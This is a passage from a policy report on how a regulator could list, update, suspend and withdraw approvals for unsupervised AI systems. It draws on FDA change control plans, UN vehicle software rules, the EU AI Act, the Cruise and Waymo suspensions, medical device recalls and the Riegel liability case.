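2. **Test protocol.** For each change, the company sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It also fixes the pass marks.
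3. **Impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests control the risks. Retraining on newer scanners could make the software worse on old ones, for example, so the protocol would need images from both.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Before releasing an update, the company checks that the change is in the description and that it has followed the protocol. If so, it can release the update without applying again, though it should record its reasoning and update the device's labelling. If the change isn't in the plan, the ordinary rules determine whether the company must apply.

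A company can't lower a pass mark because an update fails to meet it. Releasing a significant change outside the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

Plans cover only changes that would otherwise need a new application. Companies handle smaller changes through their own quality systems, so a plan isn't a full list of what may change.

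By law, a company seeking clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to one already on sale must compare it with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not a version its maker later changed under a plan. Otherwise, a version that only its maker had tested could become the standard for the next product.

*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan does not give a company blanket permission to let software learn by itself, add new intended uses or replace the model without restriction. A company couldn't use a plan to turn a test for diabetic eye disease into a test for glaucoma, or to reserve the right to switch to any language model it prefers.

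### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve software analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. It wouldn't belong on an approval register because it only assists doctors, but its first major update shows how a plan works. Version 1 used only the scan, and version 2 adds another model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity.

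*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The team included employees of IMVARIA, which makes the system.

| Measure | Pass mark | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The plan also required evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. Version 2 passed easily. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. Version 2 detected three more of the 83 patients with the disease than version 1 did, a difference that could be due to chance.

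For 29 of the 300 patients, nobody had recorded lung capacity, and the software fell back on version 1. An entry for a system like this would have to list both versions, since the software might use either for the next patient.

A margin of 10 points would be too generous for software that works alone. Small losses can also add up if a company compares each version only with the one before. Five updates that each lost three points could all pass, for a total loss of 15 points. Comparing every version with the one the regulator originally approved, as this team did, prevents this.

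Reusing the same patients is harder to defend over many updates, because later versions may come to suit those 300 people better than patients in general. As with benchmark questions, someone outside the company should keep the cases secret, replace some of them every year, and tell the company only whether each version passed.

### How many devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

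*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher count, with plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) from 2024 alone. The counting methods must differ, because *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found another 22 in radiology in 2025, which would already take the total above 43. The FDA's own records don't settle the count, because the reviewers had to resolve discrepancies between the agency's database and the device's public summary for 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans. By any of these counts, most new devices have no plan.

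Dabek and colleagues couldn't identify what was deterring companies. Plans may become more common, at least in radiology, where the FDA recently refused to waive premarket review for software that detects signs of disease.

The public learns only part of what the plans contain. Dabek's team found public information on the changes, the test protocol, the impact assessment and how the company would notify users for about 72% of the 43 plans. The radiology review found no public summary that described continuous monitoring or how far performance could fall before the company had to retrain the model.

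Of devices with a notification plan, 70% relied at least partly on changes to labelling or instructions, and 30% used direct correspondence. New instructions are a weak warning when software runs without human monitoring, because there may be no one at the clinic who reads them. For a listed system, the company should write to each clinic and the regulator should update its register entry.

### UN Regulation 156 and the software number

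A vehicle manufacturer makes the first decision about each update, but an authority must certify its procedures for doing so. The rules are in *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) from UNECE, the United Nations body that hosts the forum on vehicle standards. They apply to updates installed in a workshop as well as those sent over the air.

In the EU, rules on software updates have applied since July 2022 to new vehicle types if the manufacturer changes approved characteristics by update after registration. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* gives July 2026 as the date they began to apply to all new complete vehicles that receive such updates.

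The manufacturer considers three questions about every update:

- Would any entry in the documents behind the approval have to change?
- Do the original test results no longer cover the vehicle?
- Do any changes to the vehicle's functions affect its approval?

If the answers are all no, the manufacturer can release the update without asking the authority. A new list of restaurants for the navigation screen would qualify. New braking software probably wouldn't, because the old braking test results might no longer apply to the car. The manufacturer would then have to ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one.

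The manufacturer must record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether the manufacturer sought approval for it and whether it passed its tests. The manufacturer must also tell the owner what will change and how long installation will take. If installing the update while the car is moving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that the car can't be driven during installation.

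The regulation links approvals to software through the RXSWIN ("RX Software Identification Number"). The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so a car has one identifier for its steering software and another for its lane keeping. itemis' *UNECE R156* explains that the manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions each identifier covers. An inspector can read an identifier from the car and compare it with the approval.

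The identifier has to change only when an update leads to an extension or a new approval, so several releases could share one identifier. The identifier is enough to check that a car is within its approval, but an investigator also needs to know which release the car was running when it crashed. An entry on an approval register should contain both the identifier and the release number.

Two cars of the same model may run different software. A proposal from May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers obtain separate approvals for software on new cars and on cars already registered. It is unclear whether authorities in other countries may see the manufacturer's register of software versions, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that officials working on the rules have raised this question. A public register would give those authorities access to this information for self-driving software.

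The manufacturer has a reason to answer no to all three questions, since a yes means delay and expense. A regulator could discourage false answers by rechecking a random sample of the updates the manufacturer released without asking.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses a single test, "substantial modification", to decide when a change to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. A substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in that assessment don't count, much like changes under an FDA plan.

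The Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define those changes. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies this as an uncertainty for medical AI and notes that the EU's medical device rules have no directly equivalent concept. For now, one company may document a narrow range of retraining while another writes a description broad enough to cover almost any change.

Under the EU AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies another company's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so a hospital that retrained a triage tool it had bought could become responsible for it. This rule is worth copying in an approval register. But for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers assess their own systems, and a "new conformity assessment" only requires them to do so again. On an approval register, the regulator would have to decide whether to approve the modified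 system.

### When a supplier changes the model

Sometimes a supplier, rather than the responsible entity, makes the change. Suppose prescription software interviews patients using a supplier's language model, which runs on the supplier's servers. When the supplier updates the model, the software may ask different follow-up questions even though its own code and version number haven't changed.

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how makers should detect and evaluate such changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is considering a range of responses to changes in generative AI devices, from having the maker only document the change in its own quality system to requiring FDA authorisation first.

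The paper also suggests a confidential "Foundation Model Device Master File". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes how it would work:

1. The model's developer voluntarily sends the FDA information about the model, such as its design, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups of patients and its commitments about updates.
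2. The developer allows a device maker to refer to the file in its own application.
3. FDA reviewers read the file, but the maker doesn't necessarily see it and the public never does.

The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each maker would still have to prove that its finished device was safe and effective.

Such a file would spare 20 makers from each asking the same supplier for the same facts. But suppliers may not submit one, and Innolitics quotes the FDA as acknowledging that they have "limited incentive to disclose". A file written in March is also of little use in June if the supplier has changed the model since. The commitment to give notice of updates may therefore be the most valuable part of the file. A regulator could create an incentive by refusing to list unsupervised products that rely on a supplier's model unless the supplier has made that commitment.

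### Fixed versions, notice and repeated tests

The simplest protection is a contract that fixes the model at one version, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, so this only postpones the change. A supplier may also alter the filters or standing instructions around a model without renaming it. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers avoids both problems but has to fix any security flaws itself.

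A duty to give notice helps only if it leaves enough time to test the replacement. Ninety days would be enough for one doctor to judge 3,000 prescription renewals and for the company to correct any errors the doctor found. The contract should also let the company keep using the old version until the new one has passed the test.

Repeated benchmark runs can catch unannounced changes. Innolitics suggested nightly runs to the FDA in 2024 for this purpose. Suppose a company tests its renewal software on 200 fresh cases each night, and the error rate jumps from its usual 1% to 3%. An alarm set at six errors has a 56% chance of going off on the first night and an 80% chance within two nights. While the error rate is still 1%, there would be a false alarm about once every two months.

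The same test is nearly useless for rare errors. If serious errors rose from 1 in 2,000 cases to 1 in 500, the nightly run would turn up only about one extra error every three nights. The company can therefore use nightly runs to notice that something has changed, but it then has to repeat the full approval test.

The company also needs a fallback for when the alarm goes off, such as returning the software to its previous version or passing every patient to a doctor. The regulator should require this fallback before approval, because a company without one will be tempted to explain the alarm away.

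### Systems that learn during use

Some software updates its own model as it works. The FDA's guidance allows change plans to cover this, but these updates make an approval register hard to keep accurate. If 40 clinics each have a copy that learns from local patients, there will soon be 40 different versions, none of which the regulator has tested.

Software used without supervision would be safer if it changed only through tested releases. The company would collect data from all 40 clinics, train a new version in the background, test it and then install it everywhere at once. This is ordinary retraining rather than continuous learning, so the software would adapt more slowly. If a clinic needs a copy that adapts by itself, the plan should limit what can change. For example, it might let the software learn when patients prefer to receive reminders, but not when to renew a blood thinner.

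Performance can also decline without any identifiable change to the software. Lenz points out that the FDA's quality rules require a company to re-verify a released device when it changes the design, so gradual drift may not trigger a check. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the kinds of monitoring the agency is considering, which are repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review a sample of real cases, and tracking performance drift. The FDA has also asked whether other AI systems could do some of this work, though someone would have to evaluate those systems too.

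### Changes in the setting

A system can become unsafe because the world around it has changed. For example, a clinic might switch to a laboratory that reports creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in different units. A result of 1.2 in the old units becomes 106 in the new ones. Renewal software that reads only the number might then flag every patient as having kidney failure. If the clinic switched in the other direction, the software might flag no patients at all.

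The FDA recognised the wider problem in September 2025, when it asked for public comments on how to detect and respond to changes in performance in real use (summarised in Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Vehicles have the same problem. A taxi that met the British standard on a town's roads might no longer meet it after the council builds a tram line, even if the taxi's software has not changed. The responsible entity would have to address this, because the Department for Transport makes it answerable for the vehicle throughout its operational life.

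The clinic knows about the new laboratory and the council knows about the tram line, but the responsible entity may be the last to find out. An entry should list the assumptions the approval depends on, such as the units for test results, and the operator should be required to report when one of them stops being true.

### Five updates to one listed system

Larch is a hypothetical system that renews prescriptions for 12 blood-pressure drugs at 40 clinics, without a doctor's review, for patients aged 18 to 74. It interviews patients using a fixed version of another company's language model. Larch's own model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and anyone who scores 20 or more is referred to a doctor. The regulator has approved a change plan that lets Larch's developer retrain the risk model on new data from the same clinics and set the referral threshold anywhere from 15 to 20.

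| Update | Tests | Filing | Public entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch for the login system | Confirm that the patch works and that Larch makes the same decisions on 500 stored cases | None beforehand; report within seven days | New release number and date, marked "security fix, no clinical change" |
| Retrained risk model | The plan's protocol: 3,000 new cases with no serious error, extra cases from patients with kidney disease, and a comparison with the version first approved | No new application; send the results to the regulator before release | New model version and results, marked "changed under the approved plan" |
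| New supplier model | All the original benchmarks, then a trial on live cases with its answers hidden from patients and clinicians | New application; the old version stays in use until the decision | No change until approval, then the new model's name, version and evidence |
| Wider setting, to include patients aged 75 and over | 3,000 cases from the older group, with a doctor approving each renewal | Application to extend the approval | Old age limit until approval, then the new limit with separate results for older patients |
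| Alarm threshold raised from 20 to 30 | 3,000 cases from patients who score 20 to 29 | New application, because the change is outside the plan | Old threshold until approval, then the new one with its date and the share of patients who go to a doctor |

The company can release the security patch before rerunning the 500 stored cases, because waiting would leave patients' records exposed. If Larch then decides any of those cases differently, the patch has changed more than the login system, and the company should withdraw it or test it as a clinical change. The company should compare decisions, not wording, since a language model may phrase the same question differently each time.

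An urgent safety fix needs similar treatment even when it changes clinical decisions. The company could run a short test, then install the fix at two or three clinics before extending it to the rest, while the regulator reviews the results. The register would list the fix as temporary, and the permission would lapse after 30 days unless the regulator confirmed it. Some caution is needed because faulty updates have themselves led to recalls.

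A change to the threshold is the easiest of the five to underestimate, because a programmer can make it by editing one number. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, 7,200 score below 20 and another 900 score from 20 to 29. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 would let Larch renew prescriptions for those 900 patients without a doctor, and they would be the riskiest patients it handles alone. A random sample of 3,000 renewals under the new threshold would include only about 330 of them. Even if the test found no serious errors among them, the upper bound on their error rate would be 0.9%, nine times the 0.1% limit. The test therefore has to draw all its cases from that group.

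The process for lowering the threshold should be faster. If the company discovers that Larch is missing side effects, it should be able to send more patients to doctors the same day and tell the regulator afterwards. The regulator would still need to check that the clinics had enough doctors to see the extra patients.

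## Suspending and withdrawing approval

Some faults appear only after a system is on the register, and the regulator cannot act on them until someone reports them. It then has to decide how much of the approval to take away and how quickly. It can narrow the approved setting, suspend the approval while it investigates, or withdraw it.

### Who reports what, and how fast

Reporting deadlines vary from a day to a month.

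| Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| British user-in-charge | Incidents, to the police | As for other drivers, normally within 24 hours |
| British operator of vehicles with nobody in charge | Incidents, to a new "in-use" regulator | Not yet set |
| US driverless car companies | Serious crashes, to NHTSA | Five days since June 2025; previously one |
| US device makers | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, to the FDA | 30 days, or five working days if the danger needs urgent action |
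| US hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused | 10 working days |
| EU providers of high-risk AI, once the postponed rules apply | Serious incidents, to a national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for widespread harm or disruption of critical infrastructure |

Thirty days is too long to wait for a report on software that works alone, because the software could repeat the same error in thousands of cases in that time. But a company that must report within a day may not yet know what happened. One solution is in the draft UN rules on automated driving, which the Department for Transport says divide reports into initial notifications, short-term reports and periodic reports. A regulator could require a brief notice within 24 hours and a full account within ten days, and require the company to correct either one as soon as it learns of an error.

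The regulator also needs sources of information that the company doesn't control. In Britain, the minister will be able to require police forces and road authorities to report incidents involving self-driving vehicles. No police officer or similar official attends when prescription software makes a mistake, so pharmacists and emergency doctors should be able to report directly to the regulator.

### British powers to vary, suspend or withdraw

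The UK Parliament gave the minister these powers in sections 8 and 9 of the Automated Vehicles Act, which are not yet in force. The minister can use any of them with the responsible entity's agreement. To act without it, the minister needs one of three grounds:

- The vehicle doesn't meet, or hasn't met, a requirement of its authorisation.
- The vehicle has committed a traffic infraction.
- The vehicle can no longer drive itself safely and legally in all its approved places and circumstances.

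The second ground is very broad. The Department for Transport's examples of infractions include stopping on a pedestrian crossing and carrying a passenger under 14 without a seat belt. Legally, one such lapse could be grounds for withdrawal, although the company could appeal on the basis that the decision was unreasonable.

The minister needs stronger grounds for a permanent measure than for a temporary one.

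| Measure | What the minister needs | Can it come before the company has replied? |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary variation or suspension | A suspected ground and a plan to investigate, or an established ground | Yes, if the matter is urgent |
| Permanent variation or withdrawal | An established ground | No |

Ordinarily, the minister sends the responsible entity a notice with reasons and considers its reply before suspending or withdrawing an authorisation. In an urgent case, the minister suspends first, then considers the reply in deciding whether to lift the suspension. A suspension based only on suspicion must end when the enquiry does, unless the minister needs time to take a further step. If the entity no longer exists or can't receive a notice, the minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation by publishing a notice.

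An authorisation begins when the minister enters it in the register, but a suspension begins when the company receives the notice, or at a later time stated in the notice. The register can therefore still list an approval that has been suspended, and the person in the driving seat could believe they are still a user-in-charge when they are legally already an ordinary driver. The minister should update the register as soon as a suspension starts, and could set a later start time to let taxis finish their journeys.

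The company can appeal to a tribunal on the grounds that the breach or infraction didn't happen, that the minister got the facts wrong, or that the decision was unreasonable or procedurally flawed. The tribunal can reverse the decision or send it back to the minister. The Act expressly lets the tribunal pause a fine during an appeal but has no matching provision for suspensions, so a suspended vehicle will normally stay off the road until the company wins.

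The minister can lift a suspension at any time, but a withdrawn authorisation can be restored only through a successful appeal. A company that fixes its vehicle after withdrawal would therefore have to apply again.

### Fines, orders and no-blame inspectors

Most incidents won't lead to suspension. The Department for Transport wants the in-use regulator to start with advice and warnings. The regulator could then order the company to prevent a repeat (a compliance notice), order it to put right harm to other road users (a redress notice) or fine it. In choosing a sanction, the regulator would consider how serious the incident was, what caused it, whether it had happened before and the company's record. The department has not settled the maximum fine. It asked whether a fixed limit should be below £10 million, above £25 million or somewhere between, and whether the limit should depend on turnover.

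Separate government inspectors would investigate incidents to find the cause without assigning blame, and would publish non-binding recommendations. The department plans a "firewall" that would stop the in-use regulator from obtaining the inspectors' evidence.

Engineers may speak more openly to inspectors who can't punish their employer, as pilots do to air accident investigators. But these inspectors could discover a dangerous fault before the regulator does, so they should be able to issue an urgent public warning about it while keeping their interview records confidential.

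### How California suspended Cruise in 2023

Cruise was General Motors' driverless taxi company. The timeline below draws on the *Order of Suspension* (2023) from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the findings Cruise published from its outside review, NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023), and Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

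| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | The DMV halves Cruise's permitted fleet of 300 cars in San Francisco after a collision with a fire engine |
| 2 October, about 9.30 pm | A human driver hits a pedestrian and throws her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi runs over her and stops. It then tries to pull over with her underneath, and drags her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph |
| 3 October, morning | More than 100 Cruise employees know about the dragging. Staff brief state and federal officials without mentioning it |
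| 3 October, afternoon | Cruise sends NHTSA a written report that omits the dragging. The same day it supplies a video that shows it |
| 12 October | Cruise's follow-up report leaves the omission uncorrected |
| 13 October | The DMV, having heard about the dragging from another agency, receives the full video |
| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing |
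| November | Cruise recalls its software |
| September 2024 | NHTSA fines Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reporting |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits giving NHTSA a false record and agrees to pay $500,000 |

The DMV's order states that the video shown to its officials ended when the taxi first stopped. Cruise said it had shared the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It concluded that staff had meant to play the whole video and let it "speak for itself", but that connection problems had probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. It found that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead.

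Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of filing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. This doesn't flatly contradict the law firm's finding, which was mainly about the meetings, because the charge concerned the written report. On either account, nobody told the officials in words that the taxi had dragged a woman along the road. A regulator should require the complete recording, up to when someone takes charge of the vehicle, and a written description of every movement after the impact, so that it doesn't have to depend on a company to volunteer such a fact.

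Cruise's taxis kept running for 22 days after the crash, the last 11 of them after the California DMV had the full video. The DMV's suspension took effect immediately. Cruise could request a hearing within 60 days, but a request wouldn't pause the suspension. To get its permits back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the faults. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no time limit.

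The DMV also suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit because test cars might behave the same way as the taxi in the crash, which had been operating under its deployment permit. It let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver. A regulator running an approval register could likewise end unsupervised use while letting the company develop a fix under supervision. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

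### What California and Texas can do in 2026

California has since added measures short of suspension. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials can order driverless vehicles out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. A company that disobeys such an order can have its permit restricted or suspended.

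Police can also issue a notice to the company when its car appears to break a traffic law. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), this starts on 1 July, and the company must respond within 72 hours. The DMV can demand information about risky behaviour even before anyone has been hurt.

In November, the DMV used its power to restrict Waymo's fleet over a problem that had begun in the spring. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reported that Waymo recalled its software and kept nearly 4,000 taxis off freeways after 13 incidents involving freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo resumed freeway trips in late July after updating the software.

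On 5 November, three Waymo taxis drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Despite earlier restrictions and repairs, it found "an imminent hazard to public safety" (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips elsewhere too. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

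Narrowing the approval was proportionate because it removed the danger to construction workers while letting Waymo continue on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week. But the order became public only on 17 November, six days after it took effect. An approval register should show such a change on the day it happens.

The return in July also shows why a regulator needs a numerical test before it lifts a restriction. By the rule of three, Waymo could show that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000 construction closures if they encountered 3,000 closures and wrongly entered none. It can collect that evidence safely because it still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

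California divides its powers between two agencies. In August the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle. The Department of Motor Vehicles had already approved the area and the vehicle. As in London, a single register entry would have to combine both agencies' decisions.

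Texas long had much lighter rules. A 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless services, and lets the state's motor vehicle department restrict, suspend or revoke it if the vehicles endanger the public. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new regulations to driverless taxis that had blocked emergency crews. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a Waymo car that tried to go the wrong way along a carpool lane in March and another that drove into flood water in April. Texas doesn't appear to have suspended any company under the law so far.

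### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The best evidence on how often approved AI products go wrong comes from American medical devices. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Branden Lee and colleagues matched the 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 to its recall records. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, about 6%. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared as equivalent to one already on the market. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error.

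Listed companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. The study suggested that investor pressure might lead such companies to launch too early. Large companies also sell more units and more complex machines, which gives them more chances to find a fault.

A second study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) by Daniel Windecker and colleagues, examined 903 devices. It found that about 5% had been recalled, on average a little over a year after authorisation.

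These figures probably exaggerate how soon recalls happen. The FDA had authorised many of the devices only recently, so there had been no time for a recall in their fifth year. Some recalls concern ordinary hardware, such as part of a scanner. Most of the devices assist a clinician who may catch mistakes, so the studies can't show how often unsupervised software would fail. Still, the findings are a good reason for a regulator to watch a new entry most closely in its first year.

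A recall doesn't normally remove a device's clearance. The FDA defines a recall as any action a company takes to correct or remove a product that breaks the law, and a correction may be a software patch that takes minutes to install. Clearance is a decision about the design, so once the company has corrected the affected products, it can usually go on selling the device under the same clearance.

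Removing a clearance is hard, even when the regulator thinks granting it was a mistake. The FDA rescinded its clearance of Menaflex, a knee implant, for this reason in 2010. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled in *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* that the agency should have used the formal process for reclassifying a device, which involves notice and public comment. The FDA can still act against a dangerous product in other ways, such as ordering a recall or asking a court to seize it.

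The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices has no column for recalls, so a recalled device looks the same on the list as any other. An approval register should record a recall in the device's entry even when the approval continues, because a clinic using the device needs to check whether it has installed the patch that fixes the fault.

### Keeping a service running

When a regulator suspends a piece of software, every copy stops. There may be nobody left who is used to doing the work, whereas a hospital that suspends a dangerous doctor has other doctors who can take over.

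Suppose that Larch, the hypothetical prescription software, handles 400 renewals a day across its 40 clinics. If doctors had to take over during a suspension and spent five minutes on each renewal, they would have 33 hours of extra work a day, enough for about five doctors. Without those doctors, patients would run out of blood-pressure tablets, and the regulator would be tempted to leave faulty software running.

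The fallback that a company must have before approval should therefore cover suspensions too, and the regulator should test it each year. The regulator can also choose a measure that leaves part of the service in place:

- **Exclude a group or a place.** If Larch misreads kidney tests, patients with kidney disease go to a doctor and everyone else carries on.
- **Return to an earlier version.** This works only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault.
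- **Require supervision.** Larch still interviews patients and prepares each case, but a doctor approves every renewal.
- **Stop completely.** This is the safest choice when the fault is dangerous and nobody yet understands it.

How long patients can wait also matters. A clinic can postpone an eye screening for a month. For urgent services such as stroke assessment, which can't wait an hour, a hospital needs staff who still practise the task often enough to take over. A notice suspending a taxi should let it drop off its passengers somewhere safe rather than stop in the middle of a bridge, unless continuing would itself be dangerous.

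Most users will look at the register once, when they buy or first use the system, so changing the entry won't be enough to warn them. Every operator should give the regulator a contact who must acknowledge a suspension, and the regulator should phone those who don't respond within a few hours. A system that checks its own entry, as a car could before each journey, should switch to supervised use after a suspension.

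### Automatic triggers or case-by-case judgement

A regulator can announce in advance that it will automatically suspend any system that has a certain number of incidents. This prevents officials from hesitating because a company is popular or powerful, but a system will sometimes reach that number in a month by chance alone.

Suppose a taxi fleet averages two injury crashes a month when its software is sound, and a faulty update raises the average to six. The regulator counts the crashes at the end of each month.

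| Crashes in a month that trigger suspension | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch the fault | Extra injury crashes before suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 months | 1.2 months | 5 |
| 5 | 19 months | 1.4 months | 6 |
| 6 | 5 years | 1.8 months | 7 |
| 7 | 18 years | 2.5 months | 10 |

A trigger of four would ground a safe fleet almost twice a year. Raising it to seven would make such groundings very rare but allow twice as many extra crashes.

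Suppose officials open an investigation after a month with four crashes and take six weeks to decide. Even if they always decide correctly, they will stop the faulty fleet only after about two and a half months and 10 extra crashes, which is no better than the slowest trigger in the table.

Combining the two works better. Four or five crashes would start an investigation with a one-week deadline, and six would suspend the fleet automatically. If officials judged correctly within the week, they would catch the fault after about 1.3 months, with five extra crashes. A false automatic suspension would happen about once in five years, and officials would open about three unnecessary investigations every two years. But officials will make some mistakes, and they can't finish in a week if the company is slow to hand over its recordings. Missing the deadline should be a reason to suspend.

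The trigger has to rise with the fleet's mileage. If the same fleet doubled in size, it would average four crashes a month even when operating safely, and a trigger of six would produce a false alarm about every five months. A company that knows the trigger has a reason to leave the sixth crash out of its report, so the regulator should compare the company's count with police and insurance records.

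A trigger based on the number of injury crashes would have missed the problems at both Cruise and Waymo. A single crash revealed that Cruise's taxis might drag an injured person, and Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from its incidents on Route 101. The regulator should therefore list a few events that lead to immediate review however rare, such as a car moving with a person underneath it or the return of a fault the company had claimed to fix.

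### What a delisted entry should keep on view

A regulator that deletes an entry makes a withdrawn system look the same as one that never applied. The entry should stay at the same reference number, with its old limits and evidence still visible, and should add:

- the new status, in words such as "suspended: do not use without supervision"
- the date and time the change took effect, and when the regulator published it
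- the versions, places or patients affected
- the reason, and whether the regulator has established the fault or only suspects it
- what users should do now, and whom they can call
- what the company must prove to regain approval
- the progress and result of any appeal
- other listed systems that use the same component

A provisional listing that has expired needs its own label, since expiry doesn't mean that anyone found a fault. The same applies when a company closes a product for commercial reasons. But if it does so during an investigation, the entry should include the investigation, or companies could avoid a bad record by withdrawing the product first.

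A company that wins its appeal against a suspension should get a correction at the top of its register entry, with a link to the ruling. The dates of the suspension should stay in the entry's history so that insurers can see them.

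## How a listing affects liability

When a listed system injures someone, its listing can affect who pays in four ways.

| Effect of the listing | Example |
|---|---|
| It shields the maker from most lawsuits | US medical devices with the FDA's full premarket approval |
| It moves responsibility away from the user | The person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car in Britain |
| It is evidence that the company took reasonable care | Many US product cases, where the jury weighs it with everything else |
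| It changes nothing | An entry in a disclosure register, such as the EU's database of high-risk AI systems |

A legislature should decide how a listing affects liability when it creates the register. If it doesn't, judges will decide case by case, perhaps years after hospitals and insurers have signed contracts based on a different assumption.

### Riegel and the shield for fully approved devices

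American liability protection for medical device makers dates from a 1976 law that followed a scandal over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device launched in 1970. The device was linked to serious infections and several deaths, and thousands of people sued. According to a Supreme Court opinion reproduced by LSU Law, many people concluded that lawsuits alone could not control dangerous devices. California and other states began regulating devices themselves before Congress passed the national law.

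Federal law stops states from setting safety requirements for a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, according to the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*. In 2006, the Second Circuit noted in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that the Supreme Court had not settled whether a jury's verdict counts as a state requirement for devices with full premarket approval.

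Charles Riegel's doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen a blocked artery. The label warned against using the catheter in that type of artery, and the doctor inflated it beyond the maximum pressure on the label. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency surgery. He sued Medtronic, and in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for the company.

The majority reasoned that the FDA examines the safety of each device before giving it full approval, and that the maker then needs permission to change the design in ways that affect safety. A jury that found the design unsafe would in effect be ordering a different one. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists the claims this can block, including strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing, labelling or marketing.

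Patients can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law also makes that conduct wrongful. For example, a company that sold a version of its software the FDA had never approved wouldn't have this protection from lawsuits. But a patient injured by a device that met every federal requirement may get nothing from its maker, because the law that blocks the lawsuit provides no other compensation.

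### Most AI devices have no shield

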